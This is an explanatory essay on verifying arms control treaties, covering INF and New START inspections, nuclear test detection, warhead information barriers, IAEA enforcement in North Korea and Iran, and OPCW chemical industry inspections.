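In 1983, satellite images revealed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

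### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because finding even one missile after the deadline proves a violation.

Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, which were hard to track by satellite. Each country therefore gave the other a list of its missiles, bases and factories, and inspectors visited to check the list and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and 10 in the final years. For up to 13 years, inspectors lived beside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

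Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20 when it was in its launch canister. Inspectors at the gate could X-ray part of the missile through the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a second method, which measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their neutron patterns differed, and the measurement revealed little else.

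Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, though the treaty's ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Baker finds that the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its successors had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. American intelligence discovered the cruise missile after inspections had ended, so that case is little evidence of how well they worked.

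### START and New START

The two countries had tried out inspection on medium-range missiles before they applied it to the long-range ones that mattered most to them.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | Silos and submarine launch tubes | National technical means |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | National technical means; declarations, inspections and factory monitoring until 2001 |
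| START | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under counting rules | All of the above, plus exchange of flight-test data |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads; 800 launchers and bombers in total | National technical means, declarations and 18 inspections a year |

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, such as a serial number, and each country notified the other when one moved to another base, left the factory or went to be scrapped. By 2023 the two countries had sent more than 25,000 notifications. If an inspector found a missile whose number was not on the list for that base, the inspected country had to explain it.

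Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. In up to ten inspections a year, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, the host opened its front end with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If the host said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The other eight inspections a year covered missiles and launchers not in service.

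If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of those missiles. Twenty inspections over two years would have raised the chance to 88 per cent. Large-scale cheating was therefore risky, but a few extra warheads could easily have escaped notice.

The treaties counted warheads this way because a missile is much harder to hide than a warhead. A missile can be 20 metres long, comes from one of a few factories, and needs a silo, submarine or special vehicle. It must also make test flights that foreign radars can follow. A warhead is about as tall as a person and could sit in any guarded bunker. New START therefore left out warheads in storage and counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* gives total stocks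 of about 3,700 warheads for the United States and 4,400 for Russia, so the cap of 1,550 covered less than half of either.

### How New START ended

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would stay within the limits, and the United States then withheld its own. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Satellites alone could not confirm or rule this out.

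New START had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains, so it expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial sharply critical of Trump. American officials wanted a new treaty that included China. One of them told a conference in Geneva that an agreement with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reports. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

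No new limits have followed. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), sets no limits or deadline and does not mention verification. In December the Arms Control Association wrote that there were still no negotiations. The United States and Russia, however, still notify each other before certain missile launches and run centres that exchange urgent messages around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

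### Listening for nuclear tests

Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so checking a ban on testing requires much less access to a country. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs about 300 monitoring stations with four types of sensor:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and do most of the work for underground tests.
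- Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, where it travels very far.
- Infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and many also test for radioactive xenon gas.

Analysts locate an underground explosion from the arrival times of its seismic waves. Pressure waves travel through the upper part of the Earth's mantle at about 8 km a second, and shear waves at about 4.5 km a second. At a station 720 km away, the pressure wave arrives after 90 seconds and the shear wave after 160. The 70-second gap gives the distance to the explosion but not the direction. Analysts can find the location using distances from three stations, and more stations make it more precise.

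An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Earthquakes also produce stronger shear and surface waves for their size, and many start deeper than anyone can drill. Seismologists can use these differences to identify an explosion, but they need radioactive material to confirm that it was nuclear, and a well-sealed test may release almost none.

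The CTBTO detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the first, even though the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT and the monitoring network was only partly built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found traces of xenon that matched a release from North Korea. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and it took 55 days for a Japanese station to find some after the 2013 test.

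The treaty still has no legal force because 44 named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents thought Russia could cheat with small tests. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

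In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether very small tests would go unnoticed. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said that China had secretly tested a weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he based this on a magnitude 2.75 seismic signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. China denied the claim. The CTBTO said it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these signals were far below that level, and that it could not establish their cause from this data alone.

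Analysts often estimate the size of an explosion in hard rock with the formula

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. An explosion of 500 tonnes would have a magnitude of about 4.2. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes, although the formula is unreliable for explosions this small, and muffling could have hidden one some tens of times larger. The evidence therefore fits a small secret test without proving that one took place. The CTBTO also recorded two events 12 seconds apart, which does not sit easily with Yeaw's description of "a singular explosion".

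If the treaty were in force, its members could vote to send inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres around the site. Because it is not in force, governments can only improve their own sensors. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A US National Academies panel concluded in 2012 that monitoring makes it difficult to develop new strategic weapons in secret. An experienced nuclear state could still learn something useful from tests too small to detect.

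### The trade-off between transparency and security

The closer inspectors get to weapons, the better they can detect cheating, but the more they can tell their own government about how to attack or copy the weapons. For example, a seismic station in Kazakhstan reveals almost nothing about how a Chinese warhead works, but an inspector at a missile base learns much more.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main reason rivals keep arming when an agreement would save them both money. A deal must provide enough transparency to reassure each side that the other is complying, without making either side easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman think the transparency needed is usually more than states can safely allow. They find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers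 during the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries.

SALT I supports this argument, because satellites had already shown each country where the other's silos were, so neither gave up much secrecy under the treaty. Under START and New START, the two sides could safely disclose even the locations of their missile bases, because each also had submarines hidden at sea that could strike back, and neither had to report where they were. The INF talks also support the argument. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time after the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, because American agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States.

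China's position also seems to support Coe and Vaynman. China has about 600 warheads and promises not to use them first, so enough of them must survive an attack for it to strike back. Portal Obronny argues that sharing data on them would give an enemy targets, and that better terms would therefore not change China's mind. But a freeze at today's numbers would also leave China far behind, which is enough reason to refuse one. China's position may be more flexible than these arguments suggest. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

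The collapse of New START is harder to judge. When Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the Americans wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. If he meant it, the war had reduced how much transparency Russia could accept, as the theory predicts. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, thinks instead that Russia was using the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine, though both explanations could be true.

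The test ban fits Coe and Vaynman's argument least well. Its monitoring reveals few secrets and detects all but very small explosions, yet the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force. So states can have reasons besides protecting secrets to stay out, such as keeping the option to test or waiting for a rival to ratify first. The argument better explains which inspections states will accept than whether they will want an agreement at all.

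### Information barriers

A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to confirm that the objects a country counts or dismantles are real warheads. Otherwise the country could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons. Radiation measurements can identify plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but detailed measurements also reveal how much of the material a warhead contains and how it is arranged.

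An information barrier is meant to solve this with a sealed device that measures the warhead, analyses the data internally and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The device can check a few attributes, for example whether the object contains more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium. It can also compare the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a real warhead. The United States and Russia worked on such devices with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

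A check of attributes might pass a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon. A template check is stricter, but the device must store secret data about a real warhead. With either method, the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device to show green for any object, and the host worries that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in the device.

One precaution is to build several identical inspection devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and pull apart. They cannot take home the one they used, because it may still hold secret data. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University proposed building the devices around a processor from the 1970s. The processor is simple enough to examine closely, and its makers had no reason to tamper with it to interfere with inspections.

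### The zero-knowledge warhead check

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that never records the secret. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the warhead check, the statement is that two objects are the same.

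1. The inspectors choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile as the reference. A country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it may need to fire.
2. The host secretly prepares several identical sets of neutron detectors. It loads each detector in advance with a count that is the reverse of what a real warhead would produce, high where few neutrons get through and low where many do.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are checking.
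4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the detectors add the neutrons that arrive to the counts already there.
5. The inspectors read the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about the same number, as it would with an empty beam.

Suppose t neutrons reach a detector through a real warhead. The host preloads that detector with a count of N − t, where N is the total every detector should show. If u neutrons then reach it through the object under test, the detector shows N + (u − t). For a real warhead, u equals t, so the inspectors see N on every detector and learn nothing about t.

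A neutron count of N varies randomly by about the square root of N. If N is 5,000, the variation is about 71, or 1.4 per cent, so a difference of 5 per cent would stand out. The host has to include matching random variation in the loaded counts, or the pattern of variation would reveal information.

A cheating host could load one set of detectors to match a fake, but it does not know where the inspectors will put that set. With two sets, it has an even chance of escaping detection once and about one chance in a thousand of escaping ten times in a row. The check protects secrets only if the host is honest, because any mismatch shows up in the readings. Even an honest host could therefore reveal something secret by accidentally placing the warhead slightly out of position.

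In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and colleagues tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when cubes had been swapped. But the high-energy neutrons they used pass through uranium-235 and uranium-238 in nearly the same way, so a fake made with the wrong uranium isotope might go undetected. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a check that responds to particular isotopes, and members of the group tested it in 2018 on stand-ins containing depleted uranium. Nobody has published a trial of either method on a real warhead.

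The Princeton detectors use tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They contain no electronics, which leaves few places to hide a recorder or a switch. But the host must load them in secret and the inspectors must be sure that they work as described, so both sides still have to trust the same equipment. The inspectors also need an unbroken record of where the reference warhead has been since it left the missile. The check applies only to objects the host presents, so it cannot find warheads hidden in an undeclared bunker.

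## When a state breaks the rules or shuts inspectors out

Inspectors can report that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but they cannot punish it. Punishment requires a vote by the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board, usually another vote in the UN Security Council, and then many governments applying sanctions. A few governments have bombed another state's nuclear plants instead of waiting for this process.

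### From a finding to a penalty

The head of the IAEA tells the Board what inspectors found and how the state explained it. The Board then votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. The Board doesn't need proof of a bomb programme, or even of missing material, to find that it is. Under the agency's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice it can wait before reporting, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, points out.

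The Board also has discretion over what counts as non-compliance. When South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. The quantity was tiny and the government had come forward itself, though South Korea's alliance with the United States probably also helped.

Between 1991 and 2011 the Board found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had cooperated in exposing their own violations, so the Board reported them to the Security Council only for information. Iraq was already under UN sanctions. The Council eventually imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but not on Syria. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, so a violator protected by one of those five can expect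 little more than criticism.

### North Korea

North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, after samples had contradicted its account of its plutonium. The next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. Within weeks, the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which passed a resolution asking it to reconsider. The resolution threatened no penalty, but China still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

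In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but thought a war might follow and negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than any halt the Security Council achieved.

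The Agreed Framework broke down after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme, which had received help from the Khan network. Oil shipments under the deal stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 of the required 90 days' notice in 1993. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again, but China opposed sanctions. North Korea separated plutonium from fuel that inspectors had been monitoring and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral.

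Later resolutions banned North Korean coal exports and capped oil imports, but smuggling continued. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The inspectors and the Board had done their work in 1993, but the Council failed to act while North Korea still had few or no bombs. By the time it acted, sanctions could no longer prevent a first test.

### Iran and the 2015 agreement

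In August 2002 an Iranian exile group named a secret site at Natanz, where inspectors later found an enrichment plant under construction. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and from December 2003 until February 2006 it applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. This time Russia and China did not use their vetoes, and the first sanctions followed in December. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. From 2012, sanctions on its oil and banks did much more economic damage than the earlier ones, and serious negotiations began in 2013.

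In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment to 3.67 per cent, its stock of uranium enriched to that level to 300 kg, and its working centrifuges to about 5,000. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to make material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return for these limits, most sanctions ended. The Security Council terminated its earlier resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text that provided for this.

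The agreement restored the Additional Protocol and went well beyond it. Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, but inspectors in Iran could also monitor uranium from the mine onwards for 25 years and the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years. To run a secret plant, Iran would also have needed a secret supply of uranium and a secret rotor workshop. Instruments measured enrichment continuously at Natanz. Iran could delay a disputed visit by no more than 24 days.

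The negotiators also found a way round the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the Council had to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. A veto would bring the sanctions back, so Russia could not use one to protect Iran. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that Iran could then lawfully build a large enrichment industry.

### How inspectors lost access

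President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

A separate dispute concerned traces of uranium from an old weapons programme, which inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The Board criticised Iran several times for failing to explain them. Iran responded to one such resolution, in November 2024, by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* This added to the stock that worried other governments most.

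On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" to cooperate over the undeclared sites. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked the next morning, and the inspection never took place. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. CNA notes that before the war the agency had reported "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon. The Board's finding concerned Iran's cooperation, and its resolution did not authorise the use of force.

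The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the old UN sanctions returned that month because Britain, France and Germany had triggered the 2015 mechanism. Iran, Russia and China considered the sanctions invalid. The mechanism prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make either country enforce them. When the IAEA's Board passed another critical resolution in November, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement. Iran had by then let inspectors into most of the sites that had escaped attack. By February 2026 the IAEA had visited all but one of those sites, but none of the bombed ones.

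The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the war hit nuclear facilities, while The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* emphasises how little the agency's reporting had changed. These accounts can both be right. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, cites satellite images that confirm damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor, and to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The Khondab plant was severely damaged, but it does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards. The agency could not look inside Natanz, so it could say little more about the programme than it had in February.

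On 17 June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi signalled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5 Nashville's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's account of the IAEA's November report.

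On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had taken fifteen months to complete a step that the statute makes compulsory. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any penalty. The sanctions it might have led to had already been formally restored.

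### What inspectors cannot verify

Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the first attacks began. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas:

| Enrichment | Agency's estimate for 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |

The first row matters most. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten significant quantities, and most of the work of enriching it to weapon grade is already done. The estimate is fairly solid, since inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. But the agency aims to check such material every month, and by its report of 13 November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, exactly where the fourth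 enrichment plant is, or whether enrichment has stopped.

"The agency is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion," Grossi wrote in that report, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This is not a finding that uranium was diverted. The uranium may be under rubble, in the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored much of it, or somewhere else. As the first attacks began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material, but did not say what they were. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, The Straits Times reports. Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in Isfahan, but the vehicles could have been there to guard the uranium, repair the site or take the uranium away.

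The 2025 bombing set Iran back. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But the bombing also ended inspections, the best source of information about the uranium. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) observes that without inspectors, governments depend on their own intelligence and have no agreed facts to negotiate from.

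Earlier attacks had mixed results. Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in 2007 appears to have ended Syria's effort. But its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to turn a hesitant programme into a larger, secret one, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources.

### Who is to blame for the standoff

Britain, France, Germany and the United States accuse Iran of refusing to cooperate with inspectors. Speaking for them in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) told the Board that Iran had supplied no information about its declared sites and material. She said that no technical or safety reason now prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged plants, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

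Iran's ambassador replied that the attackers had made inspection impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) cited treaty-law rules on impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the agency had stopped inspecting first, for safety reasons, and had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material.

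Najafi's case is partly persuasive. Iran could hardly have guaranteed an inspector's safety in a tunnel that the United States was threatening to bomb again. But the war does not explain why Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, four years before the first attack. Najafi also told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations, though its president had signed a law suspending cooperation. And Iran could have sent a written account of its uranium without letting anyone into a tunnel. Its refusal is better explained by fear of what others would do with the account.

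### Inspection data and targeting

Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel. Military action followed IAEA findings in June 2025 and again in February 2026. In November 2026 Washington offered a $20 million reward for information on the Iranian programme, and Iran complained that this could tempt inspectors to spy.

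No public evidence shows that an inspector helped to choose a target. Israel cannot have planned its attack in the one day after the Board's vote, and it had extensive intelligence of its own. The location of Natanz had been public since 2002. But the fear has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used a UN commission disarming Iraq, which was separate from the IAEA, as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services. The information gathered reportedly helped to select targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

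Iran also has reason to worry about honest inspectors. The agency wants to know where the surviving uranium is, which is also what an attacker would most like to know. The agency reports to a Board that includes the United States. The agency has promised to protect confidential information, but it cannot promise that nobody will act on its conclusions. This is an unusually severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Diluting the uranium or shipping it abroad would ease this trade-off, because the uranium's location would then matter much less.

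Iran has since added to its conditions. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the attacks on them, JNS reports.

### How far the treaty slowed the spread

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy warned of in 1963. His figure is a poor baseline because he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Many forecasts of the time also counted the countries that *could* build a bomb. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviews decades of such forecasts and finds that most overstated how fast nuclear weapons would spread.

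Countries have acquired nuclear weapons more slowly since the NPT entered into force. Six countries built a bomb between 1945 and 1969, counting Israel, or about one every four years. Four have done so since 1970 (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or one every 14 years. None of the four was a treaty member in good standing when it built its first bomb. But the countries with the strongest motives and the most money would have built bombs first anyway, so some of the slowdown would probably have happened without a treaty.

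Comparing members with non-members makes the NPT look even more effective, but the comparison is skewed because governments chose whether to join. About 185 states have belonged to the treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and only eight are known to have sought them while members, if Taiwan is added to Baker's list. Five UN members are now outside the treaty, counting North Korea, and all but South Sudan have the bomb. However, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building one, and most of the states that joined had no plans for a bomb to give up.

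Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's general willingness to make treaty commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing states that had ratified the NPT with states that had not. Ratification was still associated with a lower probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, and the result held across different versions of the analysis.

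This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it does not remove the problem, because a government's general attitude to treaties does not always show whether it wants a bomb. Only about twenty countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons seriously, so classifying a few cases differently could change the size of the estimate. A given country is very unlikely to start a programme in any single year, so even a large proportional reduction in that chance prevents few programmes.

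Security guarantees and the threat of sanctions may explain some of the restraint credited to the treaty. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), find that states under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mostly as a threat. In his account, states that depended on the United States have mostly not started programmes since the late 1970s because they expected to be punished. The states that went ahead had less to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them look ineffective. If Miller is right, North Korea and Iran are a biased sample for judging enforcement.

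South Korea shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States, which had troops in the country and was financing its reactors, pressed it to give up a weapons programme. A statistical study would record that South Korea joined the treaty and then stopped the programme. American pressure explains much of both decisions, but the treaty gave the United States a specific commitment to demand and provided inspectors who could check whether South Korea kept it.

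## Inspecting the chemical industry and failing to inspect biology

Nuclear inspectors cover about 1,400 sites, most of which governments own or license closely. A ban on chemical or biological weapons has to cover industries with many thousands of private plants and laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

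### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it gives no country the special status that the NPT gives to five. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

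Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so routine inspections cover plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and other plants that could switch to making weapons.

| Group | Civilian use | A site must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas | Almost none | 100 g for medicine or research | Any declared site |
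| Schedule 2, mostly ingredients of weapons | Some, in modest amounts | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Large, for example in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Very large | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Firms report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. Britain collects figures from companies, universities and public bodies, and has 90 days after the end of each year to submit them to the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 90 countries reported relevant activities for 2024, 21 of them late. Kuwait was almost a year late. Delays matter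 because the OPCW uses the declarations to choose which sites to visit.

The lists can also fall behind the weapons. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The convention already banned its use as a weapon, but members did not add such agents to Schedule 1 until 2019.

### Routine inspections

On a routine visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Most plants get five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get 48 hours' notice and longer visits.

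Member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025). The annual number had fallen to 200 after the pandemic. India (2025) objected that 241 had been normal until a few years ago and should not count as an increase. Between 4,000 and 5,000 sites are liable to inspection, so at 210 visits a year the average site is inspected about once every two decades. The IAEA visits its average site about twice a year. Chemical inspectors go more often to the riskier sites, so ordinary plants wait even longer.

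The treaty would keep visits rare even if the OPCW had more money. For plants in the last two rows of the table, each country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants if that is lower. A country with 1,000 of these plants can therefore receive only 20 inspections a year, or one for every 50 plants.

By August 2025 the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. None is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. Inspections may have deterred governments from misusing declared plants, but a government could still make chemical weapons at an undeclared site.

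### Why companies helped to write the rules

Chemical companies advised the negotiators through their trade associations in the 1980s and let governments hold trial inspections in their plants. Hardly any of them sold chemical weapons. The industry had been embarrassed by Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran, because some of the ingredients came from Western firms. Companies expected tighter regulation whatever they did and preferred one set of rules that they had helped to write.

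Chemical firms also had secrets to protect, and Vaynman and Volpe report in *Dual Use Deception* that they pressed for limits on inspection for this reason. The resulting rules bind inspectors to secrecy and restrict how the OPCW stores and shares what they learn. Inspectors normally analyse samples at the plant. They can set the software to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that it does not identify a company's other products. This restriction is a simpler version of the information barriers that governments have designed for inspecting warheads.

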